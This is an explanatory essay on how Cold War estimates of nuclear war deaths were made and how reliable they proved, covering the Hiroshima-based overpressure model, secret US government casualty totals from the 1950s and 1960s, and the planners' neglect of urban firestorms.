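# How reliable Cold War models of nuclear war effects proved in hindsight

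## What did nuclear war models calculate, and how can they be checked?

Nuclear war models are calculations of what a nuclear war would do to people, cities and the atmosphere. US agencies began making them in the late 1940s, once nuclear weapons had become important to military planning. The historian William Burr (2023) describes how the results, usually in top-secret documents, informed war plans, arguments about the size of the arsenal and arms control decisions. The main result was an estimated death toll. Some models also estimated where radioactive debris would land, how badly the economy would suffer and, from the 1980s, whether smoke from burning cities would cool the planet.

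No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945, so nobody has been able to compare a predicted total with a real one. Some people still hold that nuclear risk differed in kind from risks they call speculative, including those from advanced AI, because analysts could compute its harm step by step from known causes. Does the record of the models support that contrast? If it does so only partly, what standard of modelling can we fairly ask of people who warn about AI?

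### What a nuclear explosion releases

The yield of a nuclear weapon is the energy its explosion releases, measured in kilotons (kt) or megatons (Mt), the equivalent of thousands or millions of tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kt. A 1 Mt weapon, a size that both superpowers kept in their arsenals, is nearly seventy times as powerful. For an explosion in the lower atmosphere, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study requested by the US Congress, attributes about 50 percent of the energy to blast, 35 percent to heat and 15 percent to nuclear radiation.

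Blast is a wave of compressed air with violent wind behind it. Its usual measure is overpressure, the rise in air pressure above normal as the wave passes, in pounds per square inch (psi). Normal air pressure is 14.7 psi. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), gives figures for a 1 Mt weapon exploding 8,000 feet up. Three miles away, the overpressure is 10 psi and most factories collapse. At 4.4 miles it is 5 psi, enough to destroy a typical house. At 11.6 miles it is 1 psi, and the danger is mostly flying glass and debris. A person can survive 30 psi of overpressure alone, far more than a house can, so most blast deaths come from buildings falling on people or wind throwing people into things.

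These distances grow more slowly than the yield. If the burst height is scaled to match, the distance *d* at which a given overpressure occurs follows a cube-root law:

*d* = *d*₁ × *W*^(1/3)

Here *W* is the yield in kilotons and *d*₁ is the distance for a 1 kt weapon. In the National Academies' worked example, 20 psi reaches 280 metres from a 1 kt explosion and 2.8 kilometres from a 1 Mt one. Multiplying the yield by 1,000 therefore multiplies the distance by 10 and the area by 100.

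The heat travels at the speed of light and arrives seconds before the blast. According to OTA, a 1 Mt explosion can cause third-degree burns up to 5 miles away, though moist or smoggy air absorbs much of the energy. The heat also starts fires, as do gas lines and furnaces broken open by the blast. Prompt radiation, the neutrons and gamma rays released in the first minute, has a short range. Anyone close enough to a large explosion to get a lethal dose is also within lethal range of the blast and heat, but with a small weapon, prompt radiation may kill at a greater distance than either.

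Fallout depends above all on the height of the explosion. In a groundburst, the fireball touches the ground, digs a crater and lifts soil and rubble, which mix with the radioactive remains of the bomb. The larger particles land within about a day as local fallout. Finer particles stay up far longer and come down across the globe as worldwide fallout. In an airburst, the fireball doesn't touch the ground and makes little local fallout. By a standard rule, the dividing height is 180 × *W*^0.4 feet, where *W* is the yield in kilotons, or about 870 metres for 1 Mt.

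Planners choose between a groundburst and an airburst according to the target. A groundburst produces the highest pressure close in, which is needed to crush a buried missile silo, while an airburst spreads moderate pressure over more factories or houses. The choice of target therefore also determines whether people a hundred miles downwind need shelter from fallout.

### From a war plan to a death toll

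Every estimate, whoever made it, follows roughly the same chain:

1. An attack scenario: how many weapons explode, with what yields, at what heights, over which targets, in what weather.
2. Physical effects: how far the blast, heat and radiation reach, and where the wind carries the fallout.
3. People exposed: who is inside each zone, and behind what protection.
4. Deaths: the share of those people who die. For blast, the standard method was the overpressure model, which carried death rates from Hiroshima over to larger weapons.
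5. Later consequences: untreated injuries, hunger, cancer, economic collapse, changes in climate.

The second link is mostly physics. The fourth combines physics, biology and building construction, and has a fair amount of data behind it, at least for radiation and the direct force of a blast on the body. The scenario has to be assumed, because it is impossible to forecast how a nuclear war would start or unfold, according to Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues (1986) in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*. Their study for SCOPE, an international committee of environmental scientists, assumed a war of about 6,000 Mt and more than 12,000 warheads, around half of what NATO and the Warsaw Pact possessed.

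One-half is something of a convention. The National Academies also used it, following their studies of 1975 and 1985, because they expected some weapons to be held in reserve, some to fail and some to be destroyed before launch. The 1985 study said this fraction should be right to within a factor of two. That is sensible, but it is still a guess about what generals and presidents would do. OTA left out the events leading up to its attacks, because it thought nobody could predict them, and assumed that no further attack would follow.

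Estimates of how many people an attack would expose depend on assumptions about behaviour. OTA pointed out that the census records where people live, but they are never all at home at once. During working hours, many would be in factories and offices, which are more likely targets than suburbs. The estimates also depend on whether people would use the best shelter available. OTA thought it unreasonable to assume that they would ignore shelters, and just as unreasonable to assume that everyone would act rationally in a crisis.

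Estimated deaths vary widely even for an attack on one city. OTA estimated between 220,000 and 2.5 million deaths across its cases for Detroit and Leningrad, which ranged from ten 40 kt weapons to a single 25 Mt one. For a whole war, Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015), in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, judge that uncertainty about the scenario can easily far exceed uncertainty about the physics.

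The later consequences are the hardest to calculate. OTA sorted its uncertainties into three groups, and analysts could calculate only the first, after making assumptions about wind, time of day and shelter. The second held effects that would certainly occur but whose size nobody could work out, such as fires and the shortage of medical care. The third held effects whose likelihood was unknown, such as epidemics or political disintegration. OTA concluded that the effects nobody could calculate mattered at least as much as the ones analysts tried to quantify. The National Academies similarly concluded 46 years later that human behaviour dominates both ends of the chain, where policy most needs answers.

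### Who made the estimates

For the first quarter-century the modellers mostly worked for the people who would fight the war, and Burr names the main groups. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a highly secret body under the White House's National Security Council, estimated what each side would suffer in an all-out nuclear war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff produced casualty figures for specific crises. From 1960 a joint staff at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska chose the targets for the national war plan. Robert McNamara's Pentagon used fatality estimates to settle arguments about weapons, and in 1962 McNamara relied on one when he advised President Kennedy against building a first-strike force. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that grew out of an Air Force project, supplied much of the outside analysis.

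War planners reasonably wanted to know what damage they could count on even if things went badly. As OTA warned, estimates made for this purpose tend to understate the damage a real attack would do.

Groups outside the executive branch began assessing the effects of nuclear war in the 1970s. The National Academy of Sciences published a study of worldwide effects in 1975, and a panel of scientists reviewed the consequences of a limited nuclear war for the Senate. The panel called for a more thorough study, which led to OTA's report, whose advisers included the physicists Sidney Drell and Richard Garwin. OTA was only partly independent, because for the largest attacks it surveyed calculations that the executive branch had already made. Later groups built their own tools. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, built a simulation that followed the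 same chain as the earlier models, using data on attacking forces, Russian targets, weapons effects, weather and population.

Insiders and outsiders also used the same numbers. The last edition of the government's public handbook, *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* by Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan, came out in 1977. Researchers still treat it as the authority, according to the National Academies. Many of its formulas, including those for blast, are fits to measurements from American tests, mostly in the 1950s.

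The United Nations has appointed a 21-member scientific panel to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war, its first broad study of the subject since 1988. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, an international scientists' organisation, described the study as still under way in November 2026.

### Five checks on a war that never happened

Models of nuclear war can't be checked the way weather forecasts are, because no full-scale nuclear war has happened. They can be compared with the 1945 bombings, weapons tests up to 1962, natural analogues such as large wildfires, other models, and reanalyses that use better data. Each comparison tests only one or two steps of the calculation, and none can show whether the modelers chose the right scenario.

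How accurate a model must be also depends on its use. Frankel and colleagues doubt that a president would decide differently on hearing 200 million dead instead of 100 million. They therefore think the available knowledge is more adequate for an all-out war than for one small bomb in one city, where a twofold error could change the response. That seems right for the decision whether to fight, but such an error would matter more to anyone planning food reserves.

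Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only direct evidence of what a nuclear weapon does to an inhabited city. Planners had expected enormous blast damage, but according to Frankel and colleagues no one had predicted the firestorms, and postwar investigators attributed most of the casualties to burns. The evidence is also imprecise. The bombs destroyed hospitals and population records, and estimates of the Hiroshima yield have ranged from 6 to 23 kt. Without the yield, nobody can calculate the overpressure a victim felt at a given distance. Both weapons were small airbursts over cities with many wooden buildings. The bombings therefore provide little evidence about megaton weapons or heavy local fallout, and none about a country that has lost fifty cities in a day and has no undamaged region to send help.

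Weapons tests produced far better measurements of fewer things. The United States carried out more than a thousand tests, about a tenth of them to study effects, and exploded its last weapon in the atmosphere in 1962. Because of these tests, air blast is probably the best understood effect. But the test sites were deserts and coral islands, and standard blast formulas still assume flat, smooth ground. Crater shape also depended on the site. Pacific craters were shallow and pancake-shaped, while Nevada craters were bowl-shaped, and researchers did not trace the difference to slumping coral until the 1980s.

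The tests could also expose an effect that no model contained. In a July 1962 test called Starfish Prime, the United States detonated a 1.4 Mt weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. An electromagnetic pulse, a surge of radio-like energy that overloads electrical equipment, knocked out street lights in Honolulu, 800 nautical miles away. Within a few years physicists had a satisfactory theory of why the pulse reached so far, but the treaty banning atmospheric tests prevented anyone from testing it.

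Some natural events resemble one part of a nuclear war. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through ash from the Indonesian volcano Galunggung and lost power in all four engines, which alerted the Pentagon's nuclear effects agency to what dust from nuclear explosions at ground level could do to US bombers. For smoke, the closest analogues are large wildfires. The National Academies accept that intense fires can push smoke to around the base of the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where particles can last for years instead of days or weeks. It is less clear whether a bombed city would do the same, because researchers know much less about what there is to burn in a city than in a forest. Past city fires may be poor guides too, because building materials and fire standards have changed.

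Researchers can compare models without any explosion. Several teams run the same inputs through different programs, and if the results vary widely, something in how the programs work is causing the difference. Climate scientists do this routinely. The National Academies found too little of it in nuclear war research and recommended a series of such exercises. Frankel and colleagues describe a case that suggests why they are needed. Two American groups modelled the economic damage from an electromagnetic pulse attack, starting from identical assumptions about its immediate effects, and their answers differed tenfold. Nobody found a clear explanation. Even if the groups had agreed, they could still have been wrong, because models that take their inputs from the same handbook share its mistakes.

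The last check is to revisit an old prediction with better data. During the 1970s some scientists feared that nitrogen oxides from nuclear fireballs would destroy much of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. A 1973 paper on the peak years of atmospheric testing found no ozone loss, and a 1976 paper on Soviet and Chinese explosions found no significant effect. By 1979 OTA thought the National Academy's 1975 study might have been too alarmist on this point. These findings count against the early ozone models, but official worry also faded because arsenals and the yields of individual weapons shrank. The American and Russian stockpiles are now about 90 percent smaller than at the end of the Cold War, so a lower estimate today may only reflect a smaller war. Testing whether the old model was wrong therefore requires recalculating the original war scenario with the new data.

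## How were deaths from blast calculated, and what totals did governments reach?

Three Princeton researchers, Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986), named the overpressure model in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*. As far as they knew, almost all government calculations of blast deaths relied on it.

### From Hiroshima to larger weapons

The method has four steps:

1. Take the share of people who died at each distance from ground zero, the point directly below the Hiroshima explosion.
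2. Work out the overpressure that a 15 kt airburst produced at each of those distances, and replot the death rates against overpressure instead of distance.
3. For a new weapon, calculate from its yield and burst height how far out each level of overpressure occurs.
4. Count the people in each ring around the new ground zero, multiply by the Hiroshima death rate for that ring's overpressure, and add up the rings.

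As a formula:

deaths = Σ *N*ᵢ × *m*(*P*ᵢ)

Here *N*ᵢ is the number of people in ring *i*, *P*ᵢ is the overpressure there, and *m*(*P*) is the share of people who died at that overpressure in Hiroshima.

The third step uses the cube-root law, which holds because a blast wave spreads its energy through a volume of air, and volume grows with the cube of distance. Going from 15 kt to 1 Mt multiplies the yield by 67 and the distance by the cube root of 67, or about 4. At Hiroshima, roughly half of the people within 2 km of ground zero died, and another third suffered severe injuries. The overpressure at the edge of that circle occurs about 8 km from a 1 Mt explosion, so the model predicts that half of those within 8 km would die. The circle's area grows from about 13 to just over 200 square kilometres. In a city with 3,000 residents per square kilometre, that means about 310,000 deaths inside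 the circle, and more beyond it.

Sixty-seven separate Hiroshima bombs, with the same total yield, would cover about four times as much ground as the single large one.

Government analysts scaled blast radius with yield in the same way. A table in the State Department's *A Study of US-Soviet Military Relationships 1957-1976* (1967), a formerly top-secret staff paper, puts the 10 psi radius at 1 mile for a 50 kt weapon, 2.75 miles for 1 Mt and 6 miles for 10 Mt, almost exactly what the cube-root law predicts. The study used 10 psi as its yardstick for damage to population and stated that anything above 1 Mt would "over-kill" most Soviet cities, which were compact.

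Daugherty and colleagues considered overpressure a natural choice, even though investigators blamed burns for most of the casualties. It was easy to calculate for any weapon, and at Hiroshima burns and blast injuries became rarer with distance in about the same way. In general nobody knew which had killed a particular victim, so the Hiroshima death rates include burns. The model uses overpressure only as a measure of how close someone was to the explosion. That works as long as the range of every other cause of death grows with yield at the same rate as the range of the blast.

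### What the bomb tests could not check

The American tests supported the third step well, but they could not show how many people would die at a given overpressure. The model's death rates were based on the effects of one small bomb on one city.

Uncertainty about the Hiroshima yield also affects estimates for larger weapons. Daugherty and colleagues assumed a yield of 15 kt. If the bomb yielded only 6 kt, the lowest past estimate, people 2 km away were exposed to less overpressure than the model assumes, and the circle in which half of the people die would have a radius of 11 km for a 1 Mt explosion. At 23 kt, the highest estimate, the radius would be only 7 km. The larger circle has nearly two and a half times the area. Both extremes now look unlikely, but planners were using these curves long before the yield was settled.

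Peak overpressure also does not measure how long the blast lasts. The wind behind a 1 Mt blast lasts about four times as long as the wind behind a 15 kt blast, so a wall that survived at Hiroshima might not survive the same peak pressure from a larger weapon. Daugherty and colleagues thought the extra damage could be considerable.

Prompt radiation causes an error in the other direction. It killed some people at Hiroshima, but its lethal range grows much more slowly with yield than the range of the blast. A model that scales up all the Hiroshima deaths together will therefore count some radiation deaths at distances that a larger weapon's radiation could not reach.

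Nobody has been able to measure the net error. Daugherty and colleagues judged that earlier estimates of blast and burn deaths were very uncertain and probably far too low, mainly because the model left out the mass fires that a large weapon could start.

### The secret totals, 1954 to 1961

American officials began applying such methods to whole countries as weapon yields grew from kilotons to megatons. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), a guide from a research group at George Washington University, traces the results through the reports of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee and its forerunners. In 1954 analysts estimated that a Soviet bomber attack in mid-1957 would kill 9.6 million people in industrial areas if the bombers came in high and nobody had left the cities. In 1957 the subcommittee estimated that an attack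 in 1960 would kill 85 million Americans, or 46 million if US air defences were on high alert.

According to Burr, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles did not at first believe a 1955 briefing on what the new thermonuclear weapons would do, and officials had to brief him again.

The National Security Council's *Report of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee* (1958) gives the best-known early totals. It describes a hypothetical Soviet surprise attack in May 1961, beginning with two 8 Mt bombs hidden in Soviet diplomatic offices in Washington and New York. In all, 553 weapons with a combined yield of 2,186 Mt explode in or near the United States, killing 12 million people at once and 50 million within a year, out of a population of 179 million. The American retaliation kills 41 million Soviet citizens immediately and 114 million within six months, more than half the population.

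The 50 million is mainly an estimate of radiation deaths. Most of the weapons fell on military targets. Blast strong enough to damage buildings covered only 4 percent of the country, while dangerous fallout covered up to half. The subcommittee concluded that fallout would more than double the casualties from blast, heat and prompt radiation. Any error in the Hiroshima death rates would therefore have affected the 12 million much more than the rest.

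The subcommittee's staff played out this war only once, with fixed rules for assessing damage, so they could not give a range for their estimate of 50 million. They admitted they knew little about the Soviet stockpile, bomber force and missiles, but still considered the imagined exchange realistic. They also found that many of the same conclusions recurred in the annual studies made since 1953, and took this as evidence that the conclusions were valid. This is weak evidence because the same body carried out all the studies.

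The 1958 scenario assumed far more Soviet missiles than existed, with 234 missile warheads exploding on American targets. As late as June 1961, the Air Force thought the Soviet Union had at least 120 long-range missiles, and the State Department thought it might have 200. By 1967 the State Department put the mid-1961 number at four. Experts cited by the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, put it at ten.

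The effect on the death toll is smaller than this suggests, because the missiles carried only 187 of the 2,186 Mt. Bombers carried most of the rest, but the subcommittee probably overestimated those too. In its scenario, 909 Soviet weapons crossed American radar lines. In 1967, State Department analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had between 322 and 359 weapons of intercontinental range in 1961, not counting nearly a thousand medium bombers that might have flown one-way missions. Unless many of those bombers had flown such missions, 50 million deaths was probably too high an estimate for the war the Soviet Union could have fought in 1961.

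Estimates of what the United States would do to its enemies depended less on intelligence and more on its own planning rules. In June 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Joint Chiefs of Staff worked out the effects of the first unified war plan. Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, reports that the full force would have killed about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people and about 104 million Chinese. The smaller force kept on alert would have caused about 80 million Soviet casualties. (The blog also gives the full-force share as 54 percent of the Soviet population, although 108 million is only half of 217 million.)

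The plan required 95 percent assurance of destroying any target that directly threatened the United States. Planners therefore assigned 1,706 weapons to 725 aim points for the alert force alone, and some places would have received several. A lower standard would have required fewer weapons and presumably caused fewer deaths.

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the Pentagon, reported a much larger figure. In his 2017 book *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalled that in 1961 the Joint Chiefs had given the White House an estimate of roughly 600 million deaths. For now the figure rests on his recollection. Burr has not found the document, but points out that many Pentagon records from those years are still unprocessed at the National Archives. The June figures, which come from a surviving document, add up to 212 million deaths for the Soviet Union and China, while Ellsberg's total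 also included the Soviet satellite states.

### Bigger arsenals or better models?

The official estimates of American deaths rose steeply during the 1960s, but the Soviet ones did not:

| Year of estimate | War imagined | American deaths | Soviet deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Soviet surprise attack in 1961 | 50 million within a year | 114 million within six months |
| 1959 | Soviet attack in 1962, US forces on alert | 60 million within a year | 96 million |
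| June 1961 | Full US war plan | – | 108 million |
| July 1961 | Soviet surprise attack in 1963 | 48–71 million at once | 67 million within a month |
| 1963 | Soviet first strike in 1964 | 93 million | about 140 million |
| 1963 | Soviet first strike in 1968 | 134 million | about 140 million |
| 1967 | Soviet first strike in 1964 | 96 million | 77 million |
| 1967 | Soviet first strike in 1968 | 112 million | 73–80 million |
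| 1967 | US first strike in 1964 | 48 million | – |
| 1967 | US first strike in 1968 | 91 million | – |

The clearest evidence on the cause comes from the National Security Council's *Oral Report* (1963), a briefing that the Net Evaluation Subcommittee prepared for President Kennedy. The subcommittee's staff modeled a separate war for each year from 1964 to 1968. They varied only the forces and the performance of the weapons, and kept the strategy, alert levels, warning and targeting approach the same. American deaths from a Soviet first strike rose from 93 million to 134 million. Since the method did not change, the whole increase came from the larger forces the staff expected the Soviet Union to have.

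The staff guessed at some of those forces. They expected the number of Soviet weapons to stay almost level while total yield rose sharply, partly because they assumed that 100 Mt weapons would enter service in 1965. The State Department's 1967 list of Soviet missiles, which included types still in development, contained no warhead above 25 Mt. In the same 1967 study, the Joint Chiefs put American deaths from a Soviet first strike in 1968 at 112 million, down from the earlier estimate of 134 million. The absence of 100 Mt weapons may explain part of the difference.

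For 1964 the two sets of figures nearly agree, at 93 and 96 million, though both came from the same military establishment.

The Joint Chiefs' other two figures, 48 million American deaths in 1964 and 91 million in 1968, appear to describe a war in which the United States struck first and the Soviet Union retaliated with whatever survived. Burr presents them as the result of a Soviet pre-emptive attack, but the study's text puts American deaths after a US first strike in January 1965 at about 25 million, close to the 28 million in the Joint Chiefs' table for that year. The later rise to 91 million reflects a change in how the Soviet Union based its missiles. In the early 1960s many stood in the open at a few sites, where an American attack could destroy them. By 1968 most were in hardened silos, and many would survive to be fired.

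Estimated Soviet deaths stayed level because American planners intended them to, so the total was more a planning requirement than a prediction. The Joint Chiefs explained that they had assigned weapons to keep Soviet losses well above a minimum set by the Pentagon. When the Soviet Union built more missiles, planners assigned additional weapons to the silos, most of which were far from cities.

Deaths also rose more slowly than the size of the attack. In the 1963 study, if the United States struck first in 1964, only 108 Soviet weapons with a combined yield of 662 Mt would get through, and they would kill 63 million Americans. If the Soviet Union struck first, 409 weapons with a combined yield of 2,584 Mt would kill 93 million. The larger attack had nearly four times the yield but would kill only about one and a half times as many people, because the first hundred weapons would already have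 hit the largest cities.

Officials using different methods reached different death totals for much the same war. For American retaliation in 1964, the National Security Council estimated about 140 million Soviet deaths and the Joint Chiefs 77 million. Different rules about which deaths to count, or different assumptions about how many bombers would get through, could explain much of that gap. The 1967 study contains a smaller discrepancy. The Pentagon's systems analysts calculated that retaliation in 1967 would kill 46 percent of the Soviet population, while the Joint Chiefs' figure of 81 million comes to 37 percent at most.

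Changing one assumption could alter an estimated death toll as much as years of weapons building. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) estimated that a Soviet attack on American military targets would kill 56 million Americans with groundbursts, but 25 million if the weapons used against unprotected targets exploded in the air. For both figures, analysts assumed that about 80 percent of Americans had improvised fallout protection. OTA later compared executive-branch studies and traced most of the differences between them to assumptions like these, which were also central to a Senate dispute in 1974–75.

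Intelligence clearly improved over the decade, which is why the 234 missile warheads disappeared from the record. The casualty method shows much less sign of improvement. Almost all the government calculations from the 1980s that Daugherty and colleagues knew of still used the Hiroshima rates.

### Effects left out and files still closed

In 1963 the Net Evaluation Subcommittee warned that its results covered only the effects that were "known and assessable". According to Burr, a 1969 study for the strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union estimated scores of millions of deaths on each side and acknowledged that this was too low. It covered even fewer effects, counting deaths from blast but leaving out radiation and mass fires. In 1958 the subcommittee had expected radiation to cause most of the American deaths. A blast-only figure was simpler to produce and may have been good enough for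 comparing two missile forces, but it would have badly misled anyone who read it as a forecast of deaths.

The National Security Archive's *Long-Classified U.S. Estimates of Nuclear War Casualties During the Cold War* (2022) concludes that such estimates regularly understated deaths and destruction. "Understated" here means that analysts left out effects they had good reason to expect, since there was no war to compare the estimates against. The criticism is fair in that sense. But the 1958 total assumed far too many Soviet missiles, so leaving out some deaths does not prove that every total was too low for the war it described.

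Very few people were able to object at the time. The Center for Public Integrity counted 44 people at the subcommittee's briefing for Kennedy in July 1961, and only 11 at the next one, after a leak to the press. A congressional subcommittee did hold open hearings in 1959 on an attack with 263 bombs totalling 1,446 Mt, and Time's *The Atom Facts of Attack* reported that experts expected at least 23 million American deaths. But outsiders could not recalculate the secret totals. Daugherty and colleagues believed that in 1986 they were the first people outside the mostly classified government world able to make such estimates themselves.

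Much of the record is still closed. As of 2014, the US government had not released any Net Evaluation report in full, and the National Security Archive had needed more than 12 years of requests and appeals to obtain the summaries for 1957 to 1963. Burr found in 2023 that the Defense Department was still withholding some estimates from the 1960s and 1970s, and that almost nothing from the 1980s or later was available. It is unclear whether the government still makes such estimates.

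## Why was fire left out, and how much did that matter?

American war planners counted only blast damage, not fire, when deciding how many weapons a target needed. They probably also mishandled fire when estimating deaths, because they used the overpressure model, which assumes that the reach of fire grows with yield no faster than the reach of blast. For a 1 Mt weapon, the model may miss more than half of the deaths.

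### How a nuclear explosion sets a city on fire

The fireball of a 1 Mt explosion grows to more than a mile across and is brightest after about one second. According to Postol's *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas* (1986), it would be 300 times as bright as the desert sun at noon when seen from six miles away on a clear day. Its heat would pass through windows and set fire to curtains and other household materials. The blast wave travels more slowly, taking 16 seconds to cover 4 miles, and starts more fires by breaking gas lines, overturning stoves and short-circuiting wiring. It also makes buildings burn more easily by smashing windows and interior walls. The blast may also blow out some fires, but OTA found that studies and tests of this effect contradicted each other.

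If enough fires burn at once, they can merge into a mass fire, or firestorm. Hot air rises over the whole burning area, and cooler air rushes in along the ground to replace it. This wind fans the flames, which heat more air and strengthen the wind. Calculations that Postol drew on gave average winds of 35 to 40 miles per hour in a lightly built American city and nearly 60 in a dense one. In both cities, the average air temperature at ground level was above the boiling point of water. A basement would offer little protection from the heat or carbon monoxide. After the 1943 firestorm in Hamburg, the rubble was so hot that nobody could enter the main fire area for two days.

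A mass fire is deadlier than one that spreads from street to street, because people have less time to get out. *A Review of the Physics of Large Urban Fires* (Brode and Small, 1986) reports that the Great Fire of London burned for four days in 1666 and killed only eight people. At Hiroshima a mass fire developed within about 20 minutes. The American firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 burned nearly four times as much ground as at Hiroshima, in a more crowded city, yet killed about the same number of people. Postol thought many had escaped Tokyo's fire because the streets were still passable and the fire took longer to build.

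### Why the fire radius is hard to predict

As yield increases, the reach of heat grows faster than the reach of blast. Blast fills a volume, so its reach grows with the cube root of the yield. Heat spreads over the surface of an expanding sphere, so in perfectly clear air the distance at which a given amount arrives grows with the square root. Going from 15 kt to 1 Mt multiplies the blast distance by about 4 and the heat distance by about 8. At Hiroshima, places where the blast pressure was 5 psi received 12 to 13 calories of heat per square centimetre. Postol's figure for the 5 psi distance from a 1 Mt explosion is about 45.

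Real air absorbs and scatters some of the heat. Brode and Small give this approximation:

*Q* = 1.07 × *W* × *T* / *R*², where *T* = (1 + 1.9*R*/*V*) × e^(−2.9*R*/*V*)

Here *Q* is the heat in calories per square centimetre, *W* is the yield in kilotons, *R* is the distance from the explosion in miles, *T* is the share of the heat that gets through the air and *V* is the visibility in miles. Seven miles from a 1 Mt explosion, with 12 miles of visibility, *Q* is about 8.5, just enough to ignite a newspaper. With 6 miles of visibility, it is about 2.4, too little to ignite even dry leaves. The overpressure would be the same in both cases.

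Besides visibility, the extent of fire depends on snow or low cloud, which can reflect extra heat onto a city, and heavily on how people have built and furnished their houses. Weapons tests produced good data on how much heat ignites particular materials, but nobody tested a large-area fire. Brode and Small varied all these factors together for a generic city. For a 50 kt airburst, they expected the distance at which half the buildings burn to lie between 2 and 6 miles in 95 percent of cases, a ninefold range in area. For 1 Mt, the average distance was about 7 miles. The range would be narrower for a particular city in particular weather.

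### The conflagration model

Postol argued that deaths from large weapons would depend mainly on the area of the fire. Daugherty and colleagues turned this idea into a casualty model with three zones:

- **Inner fire zone**, more than 2 km inside the edge of the fire: everyone dies.
- **Outer fire zone**, the last 2 km before the edge: 50 percent die and 33 percent suffer severe injuries.
- **Outside the fire**: people die at the rates seen outside the Hiroshima fire at the same overpressure.

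The 2 km figure is the radius of the Hiroshima fire. Daugherty and colleagues assumed that people near the edge of a larger fire would have the same chances as people inside the Hiroshima fire, and that anyone farther in could not escape before the separate fires merged.

For a 1 Mt airburst, Daugherty and colleagues tried fire radii from 8 to 15 km, with 12 km as the middle case. The 8 km figure follows from the cube-root law if fire scales like blast. Brode and Small had earlier estimated radii as low as 4 km, but only for extremely blast-resistant concrete buildings, so Daugherty and colleagues left out the lower end of that range.

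For a city with 3,000 residents per square kilometre, the overpressure model gave 310,000 deaths within 8 km. The smallest fire that Daugherty and colleagues considered, with a radius of 8 km, would kill about 470,000 people there, roughly half again as many, because nobody in the inner 6 km would survive. A fire with a radius of 12 km would kill about 1.15 million if the city extended that far.

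The conflagration model predicted 1.5 to 4.1 times as many deaths as the overpressure model in three hypothetical attacks on the United States, depending on the targets and the fire radius. Each attack used about a hundred 1 Mt airbursts. One hit city centres, another hit arms factories and the third hit nuclear bases and command posts.

For the attack on cities, Postol used a simpler rule that assumes everyone within 9.5 to 13 km dies. This raised estimated deaths from 14–15 million to 36–56 million. Estimated injuries fell from 22–23 million to 3–11 million, because most of the injured would die in the fire. By the same rule, an attack on the arms factories would kill 25–37 million people, more than the overpressure model predicts for an attack on the city centres. An official who relied on the older model could have greatly overestimated how far a "limited" attack would spare civilians.

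The weakest assumption is that everyone in the inner zone dies. Postol looked for survival figures from inside the Hamburg fire and found none. Wartime surveys in Germany do support the general pattern, since they found many more deaths per injury in incendiary raids than in high-explosive raids. Postol then assumed that only people already injured by the blast would die in the fire. Deaths still came to 27–33 million, about twice the usual estimate. A fire of that size could therefore double the toll even if it didn't kill everyone.

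The model is also less convincing for smaller weapons. Postol estimated that a 100 kt weapon would have a fire radius of about 4.5 km, and thought many people without severe injuries might be able to leave the area.

In an all-out attack, the choice of model hardly matters. With thousands of megatons falling on cities and industry, Daugherty and colleagues expected almost everyone in American cities to die under either model. Much of the rural population would die from fallout, and most of the survivors from hunger and disease. Fire could add few deaths to that total, so leaving it out affects the largest Cold War estimates less than those for a limited war, in which one weapon might hit a city and nothing else would kill the people on its outskirts.

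### Why planners studied blast instead

The government knew early about the danger of fire. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) describes a 1952 RAND study whose analysts expected a 5 Mt bomb to cause a firestorm out to 4 miles. They briefed officials up to President Truman. In November 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates worried that the first unified war plan demanded too many weapons because planners had counted only blast. President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, made the same criticism, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, was certain there would be many firestorms.

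The joint planning staff answered in June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur", and cited Nagasaki as a city that didn't have one. That example is questionable. Postol believes a mass fire did burn there, drawn up a valley as if up a chimney, while Brode and Small describe smaller, separate fires, with small firestorms in some areas.

Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, tried to explain this resistance in her 2004 book *Whole World on Fire* and summarised her argument in *Physics & Society* (2005). Before the Second World War, American air doctrine favoured precise attacks with high explosives on particular installations, so target analysts learned to predict blast damage. They kept that focus after the war, even though American bombers had burned dozens of Japanese cities. By the early 1950s Air Force analysts had a system that rated how well each kind of target would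 withstand blast. The experts who refined it were often civil engineers, who understood buildings much better than fires. As their predictions improved, blast came to seem inherently predictable and fire unpredictable, which gave them less reason to study fire.

The weapons tests support her account. Before a 1953 test in Nevada, engineers made a wooden house highly fire-resistant so that fire would not interfere with their measurements of blast damage. John Lewis, who planned several nuclear tests for the Pentagon, recalled in a letter to *Physics Today*, *Book Review on Fire* (Lewis, 2005), that researchers generally kept ignition experiments separate from tests of structures. The resulting data gradually replaced the Japanese evidence, and fire damage received less and less attention. Lewis blamed "group-think" and a test schedule that left Pentagon engineers too little time to understand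 one test before the next.

The government did do some work on fire. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence*, a catalogue of letters and reports, lists meetings in the 1960s and early 1970s at which contractors for the Office of Civil Defense discussed how fires spread and how shelters and fire brigades would cope. The Air Force's target vulnerability division also wrote a memorandum on fire spread in cities. Some of the knowledge therefore existed, but mostly among people whose job was to protect American cities.

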